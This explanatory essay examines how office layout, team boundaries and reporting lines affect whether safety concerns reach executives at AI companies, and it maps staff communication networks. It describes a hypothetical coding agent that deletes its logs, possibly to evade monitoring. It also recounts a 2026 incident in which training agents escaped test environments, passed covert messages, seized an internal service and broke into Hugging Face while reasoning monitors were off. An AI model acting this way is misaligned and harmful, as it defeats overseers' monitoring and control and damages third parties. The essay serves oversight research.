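# How office layout, team boundaries and reporting lines affect whether safety concerns reach decision makers in AI companies

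## What has to happen before a researcher's worry can affect a release

AI companies test their models before and after release, but the people who run the tests rarely decide what happens next. The chief executive or a few people near the top usually make the release decision, which is the choice to make a model available to the public, to selected customers or to the company's own staff. The testers' findings pass through managers, neighbouring teams, review groups and written reports before reaching them, and information tends to get lost along the way. Investigators have traced the consequences of such losses at NASA, General Motors and Boeing. AI companies now face the same problem, and their office layout, team boundaries and reporting lines may make it better or worse.

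Suppose an evaluator is testing a coding agent a week before launch. In 3 of 200 runs, the model finishes its task and then deletes the log of the commands it ran. She doesn't know whether it is cleaning up, a habit it may have learned from training examples by neat programmers, or hiding what it did. She also doesn't know that the safeguards team plans to monitor the released model by reading those logs. She has a concern, which here means a staff member's belief, with or without proof, that a model's behaviour or its safeguards make a planned action unsafe.

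The researcher's manager will probably hear about the problem first. Someone on the safeguards team also has to hear, because only that team can see that the deletions would keep its monitoring from working. Someone who knows the training data could say whether the habit came from there. The author of the report for the release meeting needs to know, and so does the decision maker, the person or body with authority to release a model, allow its internal use, or stop or restart a training or test run. If one of these people doesn't hear, the launch can go ahead without anyone having made an obviously bad choice.

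### The five stages

The route from the evaluator's screen to the release meeting has five stages.

1. Noticing. Somebody sees the behaviour and takes it for more than a glitch. Three odd runs in 200 are easy to write off as noise, especially when the schedule leaves no time to read transcripts.
2. Voicing. That person tells somebody else, in a form that the listener can recognize as a concern and not as a curiosity.
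3. Crossing. The concern gets to the team that holds the missing piece, here the people who know what the logs are for.
4. Climbing. It passes up through managers and review groups to the decision maker without losing its point. "The model sometimes deletes its logs and our monitoring relies on them" can easily become "minor logging issue, under investigation".
5. Weighing. The decision maker understands the concern and sets it against the reasons for going ahead.

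A worry can get through all five without stopping the launch. The route has still worked if, for example, the safeguards team arranges to copy the logs somewhere the model can't touch and the company then launches on the planned day.

Each stage depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. In an invented example, a concern has a 90% chance of passing each of four stages and a 30% chance of passing the crossing stage, so about 20% of concerns pass all five. Making one of the 90% stages perfect raises the total to 22%, while raising crossing from 30% to 60% doubles it to 39%. A hotline helps with voicing, so it will change little if a company's main problem is that teams don't know what other teams need to hear.

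### Who decides at the main companies

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company makes release decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several functions, reviews the evidence on each model the framework covers and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes all final decisions and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The advisory group has no veto, and leadership can decide without it so that it cannot "filibuster", in OpenAI's word. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

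The evaluator's three runs would enter this process through the Capabilities Report, which contains test scores and any "noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results". After reading it, the advisory group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper research. A companion Safeguards Report would be the natural place to record that the monitoring relies on logs the model sometimes deletes. Someone other than the evaluator may have to write these entries.

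Whether a worry can affect a release also depends on how the danger is classified. OpenAI built the framework around three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that undermines its own safeguards falls under a separate list of "research categories", and OpenAI requires the safety argument to withstand such behaviour only if the model has already reached a High or Critical rating in one of the three main areas. Staff may request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and they may report suspected violations of the framework or problems with its implementation. It is less clear where an evaluator should go if everybody has followed the rules and she still thinks the model is unsafe.

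OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document for Californian and European law, lists employee escalation, automated monitoring and user feedback among the ways the company may detect a safety incident. For the governance of deployment, it refers readers back to the 2025 appendix. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a faster process for training and test runs. When automated monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are paged. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. So the authority to pause a run sits much lower in the company than the authority to hold back a release, at least when the alarm is automated.

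OpenAI announced in that same August post that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it still applied the existing version and gave its Astra model the first Critical rating for cyber capability.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff responsible for implementing the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It has internal experts draft a Risk Report, which colleagues check for gaps and weak methods. The report and the criticism then go to the two decision makers. After deciding, they share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust,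 a separate body that elects members of the board. If the feedback included an evaluator's objection, it would therefore reach the board and the Trust even if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had overruled it.

The board and the trust usually learn of the decision after the two officers have made it. Anthropic requires explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk," the argument that the company's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models already create.

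A researcher who becomes worried a week before launch may find that no Risk Report is due, because the reports come out every three to six months and not with each model. Anthropic does promise a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, but the policy does not specify who attends that discussion or how a tester gets something onto its agenda. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the review before internal use in a separate section.

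The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* assigned approval of response plans to corporate governance bodies. It named three councils as examples, two inside Google DeepMind and one at Google, but did not specify which had final authority. The company has since revised the framework.

AI companies' safety frameworks often leave it unclear who holds final decision or veto rights. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven scored 0% on internal audit. The scores measure what companies have written down, which may be more or less than what they do, and they predate Anthropic's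 present policy.

Much of this process stays private. When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, the newsletter Obsolete pointed out that the document did not name the advisory group's members, though a spokesperson named the chair. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks contain no figures on how often leaders reject advice or how many staff concerns reach them. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details about safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was never possible to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

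### Three features of structure

The published paths start once a concern is already in a report. Whether it gets that far depends mostly on the ordinary arrangement of the company. Three features of that arrangement are easy to confuse: office layout, team boundaries and reporting lines.

Office layout here means the desk, floor, building, city or home office where someone works. Team boundaries determine which tasks, documents and data belong to each group, wherever its members sit. An employee's reporting line is the chain of managers above them, who set their work, pay and promotion.

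The evaluator's case shows why they need separate treatment. If her desk is moved next to a safeguards engineer's, she may mention the deleted logs over lunch, but she will still have the same manager. If the company merges the two teams, she will see the monitoring plan and spot the problem herself, but she may keep quiet if the head of the merged team has promised the launch date. If she gets a manager with no stake in the launch, she may speak up at once, but she still won't know what the logs are for. This suggests that seating and team boundaries should matter most for crossing, and reporting lines for voicing and climbing, though evidence from other industries only partly supports that hypothesis.

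Office layout, team boundaries and reporting lines tend to change together, because companies usually seat a team in one place under one manager. Outsiders can seldom tell which of these changed in a reorganization, or even whether there was one. For example, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July and the company's reply that the team remained.

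### The rival explanation

Many people who have worked in AI companies would say that leaders usually hear safety concerns and understand them well enough, but go ahead because a competitor is about to launch, investors are waiting, or the person objecting has no power to stop them. The discussion so far has assumed instead that concerns fail because they do not reach decision makers. If most failed concerns are overruled in this way, moving desks and redrawing organization charts will achieve very little, and the remedies lie in incentives, in law, or in giving somebody a veto.

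Statements by former OpenAI employees support this view. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the safety of future systems, said on leaving in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". A former senior employee told Obsolete that Aleksander Mądry, until his reassignment that July, had been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". This complaint was about power, and the same article also reports the other former employee's complaint about silos.

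The companies' own documents also acknowledge that competition can influence safety decisions. Anthropic concedes that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the rival.

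But leaders have sometimes accepted costly delays. In 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace. These cases count against the strongest version of the rival view, in which commercial pressure always wins. They are weaker evidence that information from lower-level staff makes the difference, because OpenAI acted after its models had broken into another company's systems, and Amodei, as chief executive, was already in a position to act on his own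 concern.

The two explanations predict different things about a failure. If structure was at fault, the records should show that the decision maker learned of the concern late or never, and that people acted once they knew, whereas if incentives were at fault, they should show that an informed decision maker went ahead. But commercial pressure also affects the earlier stages. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days, and testers with only days will notice less. Staff who have watched colleagues lose the argument may stop raising concerns. Commercial pressure may therefore have stopped a concern lower in the company, before it could reach the decision maker.

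No published study has measured how office layout affects whether safety concerns get passed on inside an AI company. There is research on how engineers, scientists and office workers communicate, which mostly counts conversations and messages of every kind, and there are official inquiries into accidents elsewhere. Because inquiries begin with a disaster, they describe many warnings that failed and few that got through. The evidence from AI companies themselves consists of what former staff have told reporters and what the companies have chosen to disclose. One unusually detailed disclosure is OpenAI's technical report on the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In it, OpenAI recorded that an internal team had observed warning signs in late May, but that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see their significance in early July.

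## Tracing where a warning stopped: OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got out of their closed test environments, left messages for one another without permission, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Some OpenAI staff had seen some of this behavior weeks before the break-in. OpenAI later published a dated account of who saw what.

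To trace a warning, an investigator picks a decision that it might have changed and looks for the point where the information stopped. The most useful decision here is the one to restart OpenAI's cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face. The work then goes roughly like this:

1. List everyone who held a relevant piece of information before the decision, with the date on which they got it.
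2. Find out whom each of them told, when, and in what words. Chat messages, tickets and on-call handover notes are better evidence than memories.
3. Find the last person who had the information and the first person who needed it and didn't have it. The warning stopped between those two.
4. Decide which stage failed there: noticing, voicing, crossing to another team, climbing to the decision maker, or weighing.

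Outsiders can do most of the first step for OpenAI and part of the third. The second step requires internal records that the company has not published.

### The dates

Most of the chronology comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. A shorter post from the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains some of the reasoning.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
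|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | The responders and on-call staff |
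| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident | Incident leaders knew of the takeover, but not of the message board or its significance |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resumed | As on 5 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert led responders to the agents' activity, and they began stopping the tests | The responders, who made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

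The late May entry is the earliest and the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the team told anyone. The team may have taken the behaviour for a glitch (noticing), worried but kept quiet (voicing), discussed it only among themselves (crossing), or told a manager who let it drop (climbing). The published facts fit all four explanations, and each would call for a different remedy. An investigator inside the company would look for a message or ticket from the last week of May. If one exists, the team noticed and spoke up, and the investigator would next examine what the recipient did with it.

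OpenAI also doesn't say who could have stopped the runs. The agents' messages began in training runs, while the June and July alerts came from cybersecurity tests. The people in charge of the May runs may therefore never have dealt with the people who responded to the June alerts.

A month later, the responders knew much more. They had identified the message board, linked it to a particular test, and seen that agents were using the same service to move around the network. The on-call staff then made their own assessment and concluded that the test could continue. OpenAI says they "advised" this, but doesn't say whom they advised or who had the right to stop the test. It has since promised to clarify who can stop or restart a run, so the staff may not have been clear about this either.

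What the responders had learned did not reach the leaders responsible for incident detection and response, who eight days later still did not know that the message board existed. Judging by their job descriptions, the responders and these leaders belonged to the same function. If so, the information did not have to cross a team boundary, and moving the security staff closer to the researchers would not have fixed this failure.

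Weekends may have played a part, since 27 June was a Saturday and both 5 July, during the American Independence Day weekend, and 19 July were Sundays. OpenAI does not discuss staffing, but weekend alerts usually go to whoever is on call. Colleagues learn about them on Monday only if that person writes a note or sends a message, so where people sit has little effect on whether they find out.

By 5 July the leaders knew that agents had taken over a shared service. The security team blocked the route the agents had used, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's developer. Restarting the tests two days later would have seemed reasonable to someone who saw only a break-in through faulty software.

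OpenAI had trained the agents that later attacked Hugging Face during the weeks when the message board was up and the internet was accessible. Its investigation found that training had reinforced their habit of communicating through improvised channels. Rebuilding the service deleted the messages but didn't remove the habit, and the agents had a new board by 8 July. A leader who knew this would have had a reason unrelated to the software flaw to keep the tests off, but might still have restarted them.

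After the restart, OpenAI was slow to notice the problem. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company learned only about a week afterwards that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It would help to know whether anyone involved in that contact had heard about the agents that got online in May.

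OpenAI caught the agents partly by luck, because the 19 July alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced it to the same cybersecurity test as the June alert, and this time they began shutting the test down. The agents had gone much further by then, so the stronger response is only weak evidence that staff had become more cautious.

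### Passing on and recognizing

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs. An investigator should distinguish between a failure to pass on information, where it never gets from the person who has it to someone who needs it, and a failure to recognize it, where someone has the information but doesn't see why it matters.

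One way to tell whether the problem was passing on information or responding to it is to consider what the incident leaders would have done if someone had told them on 5 July that agents in separate tests were passing messages to each other. If they would have kept the tests off, the problem was that the information didn't reach them. If they would have reacted as the on-call staff did on 27 June, a better reporting route would have changed nothing.

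OpenAI's account contains both kinds of failure. OpenAI says that neither the board's "existence" nor the communication's "significance" was apparent to the leaders. They could hardly have judged the significance of something they hadn't heard of, so in their case the first failure was in passing the information on. The on-call staff in June had the information but, in OpenAI's later view, misjudged it.

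The two failures also reinforce each other. On-call staff have no reason to ring a leader on a Saturday if they see nothing serious, and they may see nothing serious because another team has the knowledge that would alarm them. A security engineer could reasonably regard the message board as misuse of a file service, while a researcher who studies how training shapes models might see agents learning to cooperate around restrictions and worry about what the next round of training would do. OpenAI favours this type of explanation. It wrote that such behaviour does not "always fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take specialists from alignment, safety, security and post-training, the late stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

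If that is right, the misjudgement on 27 June was partly a crossing failure, because the responders lacked a colleague who could tell them what they were looking at. This is the incident's strongest support for the idea that team boundaries matter. But the explanation comes from the company itself, after the event, and it is a rather comfortable one, since it blames categories. It also fits the May sighting poorly, because an agent reaching the internet from a supposedly closed environment is an ordinary security problem that any security team would have known how to classify.

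Press coverage sometimes treats a company as if everyone in it knew the same things, which hides where a warning stopped. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* stated that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet, when it was one team that knew. When tracing a concern, it helps to replace the company's name with a person or team wherever a source says the company "knew", and to leave a blank where nobody can identify one.

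### Guarding against hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once you know it. Anyone who has read about the break-in will find the late May sighting alarming, but the team that made it had seen one agent using the board and some unauthorized internet access, at a company where models cheated on their tasks all the time. OpenAI calls the fight against such cheating a "constant effort".

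The main protection is for the investigator to work forward, taking each date in turn, setting out only what people had in front of them that day, and asking what a competent person would have done with it. The investigator also keeps later vocabulary out of the file. "Message board" describes well what the agents eventually built, but whoever saw it in May may have written "agent left a file in the package store", which would have worried fewer readers. The word "disallowed" needs the same check, because OpenAI deliberately gave agents internet access in some of its experiments. If the team knew in May that the access broke the rules, its silence or its manager's silence is harder to excuse than if somebody worked that out in August.

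OpenAI gave two different verdicts on the early signals. In its technical report, it wrote that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the companion post it wrote that they "should have". The second claim is stronger. It means that staff fell short of a standard they were able to meet with what they knew at the time, while the first means only that some chain of events would have led from the signal to a response. OpenAI has not published the standard, and it has published little of what the staff knew.

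The way investigators build an account of an accident adds to the bias. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test and the attack but did not mention May or June. Over the next five weeks, investigators worked backwards from the damage and found earlier signs. That is a sensible way to find causes, but the resulting list contains only the warnings that came true.

The investigator also needs a list of warnings that came to nothing. In an invented example, on-call staff deal with 60 alerts in May and June about agents misbehaving in tests, and one of these precedes a serious incident. Stopping the test every time would have meant 59 needless stoppages, and it would be hard to blame anyone for letting most of the tests run. But perhaps only 5 of the 60 alerts, including the one before the incident, involved agents communicating between separate tests. Stopping for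 those alone would have meant only four needless stoppages, and the decision of 27 June would start to look like an avoidable mistake. OpenAI has not released the real figures, so nobody outside the company can say which situation the staff faced.

OpenAI could find out more by giving the 27 June file, exactly as it stood that day, to on-call engineers who don't know which alert it was. It would mix in files from alerts that led to no incident and ask the engineers which tests they would stop. If most of them would let the 27 June test run, the on-call staff made an ordinary judgement, and the company needs better training or rules more than different people. The incident is so well known that OpenAI would have to disguise the details heavily.

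The same caution applies to remedies. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But for its retrospective review, the company used what it learned from its investigation to tune its monitors to better catch the behaviours in this incident. It isn't clear how much of that tuning is in the monitors now in use. A monitor that does well on the events it was tuned for may do much worse on the next incident.

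Paging staff also doesn't necessarily stop a test. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff received an alert, investigated it correctly, and let the agents continue. Another alert on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if someone had responded differently, which OpenAI's new escalation rules are meant to bring about.

### The warning that did reach executives

So far the case looks like a failure of structure, in which the people running the response lacked information that others had. A separate warning did reach top executives, according to a *New York Times* story that ran in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two employees emailed them months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible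 so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures afterwards.

On this account, the concern got through the voicing and climbing stages without trouble and failed at the last stage. It is close to a pure case of an overruled concern, meaning one that reached the decision maker, was understood, and did not change the decision. The reply about the schedule shows that the executives read the emails, but not whether they understood how badly an unmonitored test could go. The employees themselves may not have known.

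OpenAI disputes the general picture. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri that the company takes every security report and concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them. Employees said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. That suggests who could have acted, but it doesn't establish that Brockman or Stuckey received the emails or led the response on 5 July.

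The two warnings may be connected. The employees complained about monitoring during tests, and in July OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on the test that went wrong. If the emails asked for something like those monitors, then the executives' refusal contributed to the later failure to notice the problem, and commercial pressure had caused harm well before anyone had a specific danger to report. The published excerpts are too general to show whether the emails asked for this.

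Company structure alone doesn't explain the incident, because a better route upward would not have helped two people who had already reached the top. Commercial pressure alone doesn't explain it either, because the leaders who restarted the tests in July did not know something that the responders had found in June. Pressure to release on time may have made them quick to restart, but OpenAI's account gives no reason to think that they knew about the message board and decided to ignore it.

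### What outsiders still can't tell

OpenAI does not say which team saw the signs in May, where that team sat or to whom it reported. The case therefore can't show that office layout was the cause, and it provides only indirect evidence about team boundaries and reporting lines. The reported reorganization of OpenAI's preparedness team can't be the explanation, because it came at the end of July, after the break-in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*.

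The decisions in this case also differ from decisions about a public release. Staff were deciding whether to stop or restart a test, over a weekend or within a couple of days, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Release decisions usually allow more time and involve more reviewers. They also come under more commercial pressure, although the reply to the two employees suggests that release dates were already affecting the tests.

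Nearly all of the information about May and June comes from OpenAI, which has legal and commercial reasons to be careful about what it admits. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, covered only 7 to 13 July. More evidence may emerge because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states had earlier told the company to preserve its documents. If those records become public, the most useful would be anything the May team wrote to people outside the team and the note the on-call staff left after the alert on 27 June.

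## Mapping who actually talks to whom

An organization chart shows who manages whom, but not whether an evaluator has ever spoken to the engineer whose monitoring depends on her findings. At OpenAI, a chart would not have shown whether the team that saw the message board in May ever talked to the people who answered the alert in June. To look for such gaps before anything goes wrong, a company can map its ties (the working relationships through which two people regularly exchange information) and compare the map with the chart.

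Managers often know less than they think about who talks to whom. Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), drawing on their work with companies, report in *Informal Networks* that managers can often describe the links among the five or six people closest to them but are usually wrong about everyone else. One chief executive, whom they call David Leers, believed that the head of his main design group was at the centre of the group's trust network. The staff's own answers put the man, who regularly told people they were stupid, at its edge.

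### Collecting the ties

A useful map starts from a particular decision, such as whether to release a coding agent that deletes its logs. The mapmaker lists the people who might have evidence, the people who decide, and anyone who normally carries information between them. In this example, they are the evaluators, the safeguards team, the people who know the training data, the people who write the release report, the review group and the chief executive. It also helps to ask each team what it relies on other teams to tell it, because a missing connection between two teams matters only if one needs information from the other.

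A survey of who talks to whom should let people type in any name, because the first list will leave people out. When Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, surveyed the supply-chain managers of a large American electronics company, they named 480 of their fellow managers as people they discussed work with, and 592 people who weren't on his list.

Krackhardt and Hanson ask separately whom people talk to, whom they go to for advice, and whom they would trust with a confidential worry, because the answers differ. In one of their examples, many staff relied on one engineer for technical advice, but he was linked by trust to only one colleague. An evaluator might ask someone like him how the logging works and never mention that she thinks the launch is unsafe. For safety concerns, the question about trust probably matters most.

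Some people claim to talk to everyone, so Krackhardt and Hanson discard any tie that only one of the two people reports. That rule loses a lot of data when many people don't reply. Burt got answers from 68% of his managers, and at that rate both members of a pair would have replied in only about 46% of cases. Discarding mismatches also hides disagreements about who talks to whom. In one bank branch that Krackhardt and Hanson studied, many tellers said they talked to their supervisor about work every day, while she reported talking to only half of them. Similarly, an evaluator may believe she has told her manager about a problem that the manager doesn't remember hearing about.

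The other method uses metadata, which records who wrote to whom and when, but not what they wrote. It covers everyone and doesn't rely on memory, but mass messages can obscure direct contact. *Discretion Within Constraint* (Kleinbaum, Stuart and Tushman, 2013) found that emails to more than four people made up 17% of one company's messages but just over half of all its sender-recipient pairs. The study excluded these emails when counting direct contact. Large meetings need to be excluded from calendar data for the same reason, since one invitation to a 20-person release meeting would create 190 apparent ties.

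### Path length, betweenness and dependence

On the finished map, each person is a dot and each tie is a line. The path length between two people is the smallest number of ties that connect them. It is one if they talk directly, and two if they don't but share a contact. A concern can get lost or softened each time someone passes it on, so longer paths are riskier.

A person's betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other people that run through that person. When several equally short paths join a pair, *Centrality in Social Networks* (Freeman, 1978) counts fractions, so someone on one of two such paths gets half a point for that pair. If g(i,j) is the number of shortest paths between persons i and j, and g(i,j,k) is the number of those that pass through k, then k's betweenness is the sum of g(i,j,k) / g(i,j) over all pairs of other people. Among n people, the highest possible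 score is (n² − 3n + 2) / 2, which only the hub of a star-shaped network reaches.

A broker is a person who connects two groups that otherwise have few or no ties. Dependence on a single broker is the number of pairs of people who would lose every path to each other if that broker left.

Suppose six evaluators all talk to each other, and so do six safeguards engineers, but the only tie between the two teams is between Priya, an evaluator, and Tom, an engineer. All 36 pairs with one person from each team depend on that tie. Priya and Tom are one step apart, the ten pairs that include only one of them are two steps apart, and the other 25 are three steps apart, for an average of 2.67. Priya is on the shortest path between each of her five teammates and each of the six engineers, so her betweenness is 30 out of a possible 55. Tom's is also 30, and everyone else's is zero.

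If Priya leaves, the remaining five evaluators have no path to any of the engineers, and all 30 pairs are cut off. Filling her position on the organization chart the next morning won't restore those paths, because her replacement won't know Tom.

Now add a second tie between the teams. It could run from Priya to another engineer, Mei, or from another evaluator, Sam, to Mei.

| Ties between the teams | Average path between the teams | Priya's betweenness | Pairs cut off if Priya leaves |
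|---|---|---|---|
| Priya–Tom | 2.67 | 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Priya–Tom and Priya–Mei | 2.50 | 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Priya–Tom and Sam–Mei | 2.39 | 12.5 | 0 of 30 |

Giving Priya a second contact protects the company if Tom leaves but still leaves it dependent on her. A tie between Sam and Mei removes that dependence but shortens the average path by only about a tenth, so a company that tracked only that average would hardly notice the difference. The tie also makes it harder for Priya to water down a finding unnoticed, because the engineers may hear Sam's version too.

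These measures assume that information takes the shortest route, but it often doesn't. *Betweenness Centrality*, an online explanation of the measure, gives the example of hearing news about a friend from a mutual friend rather than from the friend. An evaluator may also pass a concern through a longer chain of people to avoid a colleague she doesn't trust, which is a reason to draw the trust network separately.

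### How structure shapes contact

Kleinbaum and colleagues studied how often people at work choose contacts of their own sex. To do that, they had to estimate how much business units, job functions and offices shape contact. A large information technology company, which they call BigCo, gave them internal email records for 30,328 employees in the United States between September and December 2006. The company had removed the emails' content and encrypted the names, but supplied each person's business unit, job function, salary band and office.

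The researchers sampled 15,240 of these people to match the company's American workforce by rank and broad type of job. Of the roughly 116 million possible pairs, fewer than one in 200 exchanged any direct email. The researchers then estimated how the amount of email between two people varied with what they had in common, holding the other factors constant.

| What two employees share | Email compared with an otherwise similar pair |
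|---|---|
| Business unit | 6.2 times as much as a pair in different units |
| Job function | 2.1 times as much as a pair in different functions |
| Job function and specialism within it | 6.8 times as much as a pair in different functions |
| Office | 5.5 times as much as a pair 100 miles apart |
| Office | 8.6 times as much as a pair 1,026 miles apart, the average distance |

At BigCo, people in the same business unit often worked in different offices. Sharing a unit and sharing an office were almost uncorrelated, so the study could separate the effects of two things that tend to change together in an AI company. Both had large effects on how much email people exchanged. By these estimates, two people in the same building but different units exchange somewhat more email than two people in the same unit who are a thousand miles apart. Even short distances seem to matter. The study's equation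 implies that people in the same office exchange about 2.6 times as much email as people in offices a mile apart, though that figure relies on a smooth curve fitted to much longer distances.

The effect of boundaries between business units may be a poor guide to AI companies. Large firms design these units to run independently, whereas evaluators and safeguards engineers work on the same model and need each other's results. These two groups are more like separate job functions, and the estimated effect of a boundary between functions was smaller unless people's specialisms also differed.

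The study provides little evidence about reporting lines because the researchers couldn't observe them directly. They grouped reporting lines with committees and task forces, and inferred them all from the mass emails that two people had both received. Receiving three of the same mass emails in September was associated with 14% more direct email between two people over the next three months. Rank also made some difference, with two people in the same salary band exchanging about 43% more email than two people in different bands. This barrier is modest compared with the others, but a concern has to cross it several times to reach a decision maker.

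Inside offices, men exchanged 60% more email with other men than with women. People tend to chat casually with others like themselves, so a concern that spreads through lunch conversations will reach some colleagues sooner than others. Across units and offices, women also wrote to each other more than to men, and this kind of similarity can help connect separate teams.

These findings describe one company in 2006. Some employees may have moved to be near people they already worked with, in which case location explains less of the contact. Data from a single point in time also can't show what happens when people move apart, but a later study of remote work at Microsoft could examine this.

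### Structural holes and the power to withhold

Maps of large organizations usually show dense clusters with few ties between them. Burt (2000), in *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, calls the gaps structural holes. The people on either side may know of each other, but they are busy with their own work and don't follow the other group's. Someone with contacts on both sides hears things earlier and can see what one group's news means for the other. If Tom has told Priya about the monitoring plan and an evaluator mentions the deleted logs to her, she may be the first to realize that the plan won't work.

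The same position gives Priya power, because neither team can easily check what she passes on. She can move what Burt calls "accurate, ambiguous, or distorted information" between them. For example, she can tell the evaluators that the engineers are looking into a concern, and tell the engineers that the evaluators aren't sure it's real. She may mean no harm and just want to spare Tom a false alarm in launch week.

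Burt's 2004 study tested the theory's claim that people who span structural holes have better ideas. He asked 673 managers to suggest one change that would improve the company's supply chain, to name the people they discussed their work with, and to say how often those people talked to each other. Two senior managers then rated the 455 ideas he received, without knowing whose they were. Among managers whose contacts were the least connected to each other, the average rating was 2.4 on a five-point scale, and both senior managers dismissed 14% of the ideas. Among managers whose contacts mostly talked to each other, the average was 1.5, and both dismissed 43%. Job rank no longer predicted the rating once Burt took these networks into account.

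But 31 percent of the managers who offered an idea had discussed it with nobody, and the others had mostly discussed it with close colleagues. Ten months later, Burt asked the person then running the supply chain about 100 of the most promising ideas, who knew of efforts to win support for only 16. So an employee who sees how two teams' information fits together may still tell only close colleagues. Safety concerns could spread even less, because a worry about a launch may not reflect well on the person who has it, as a good idea does.

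Companies may also give brokers a reason to guard their position. Burt estimated that managers with the most open networks had a 68% chance of a promotion or an above-average raise, compared with 28% for those with the most closed networks. He couldn't show that brokerage caused the rewards, but a manager who believes it does has a reason to discourage Sam from talking to Mei. A company that wants the second tie may have to arrange it itself.

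Introducing an isolated evaluator to one well-connected colleague may not solve the problem either. According to Chicago Booth's *Neighbor Networks*, Burt's later results suggest that brokers benefit because they learn to use their exposure to different ways of thinking. Researchers used to assume that brokers benefit because information flows to them, in which case knowing a broker should help too. If the later results are right, at least a few evaluators need enough direct contact with the safeguards team to understand its work.

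Burt also mapped the 89 most senior people in the supply chain. Of the 514 ties among them, only 15 ran directly between business units, and most of the rest were within a unit or went through headquarters. When he removed the headquarters managers from the map, the average path between the others rose from 3.2 steps to 5.2. An AI company could run the same test by removing the people who coordinate its releases from its own map and seeing which teams can still reach each other.

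### Contact without candour

A line on the map shows that two people are in contact, but not what they discuss. OpenAI's responders and the leaders of incident response probably exchanged messages all the time, so a map made from metadata in early July might have looked healthy even though the leaders didn't know about the message board. In Krackhardt and Hanson's study of 24 bank branches, the number of ties did not distinguish the most profitable branches. Branches where people at all levels talked in both directions were 70% more profitable than those where communication between superiors and staff ran one way, although good results may have made people more willing to talk.

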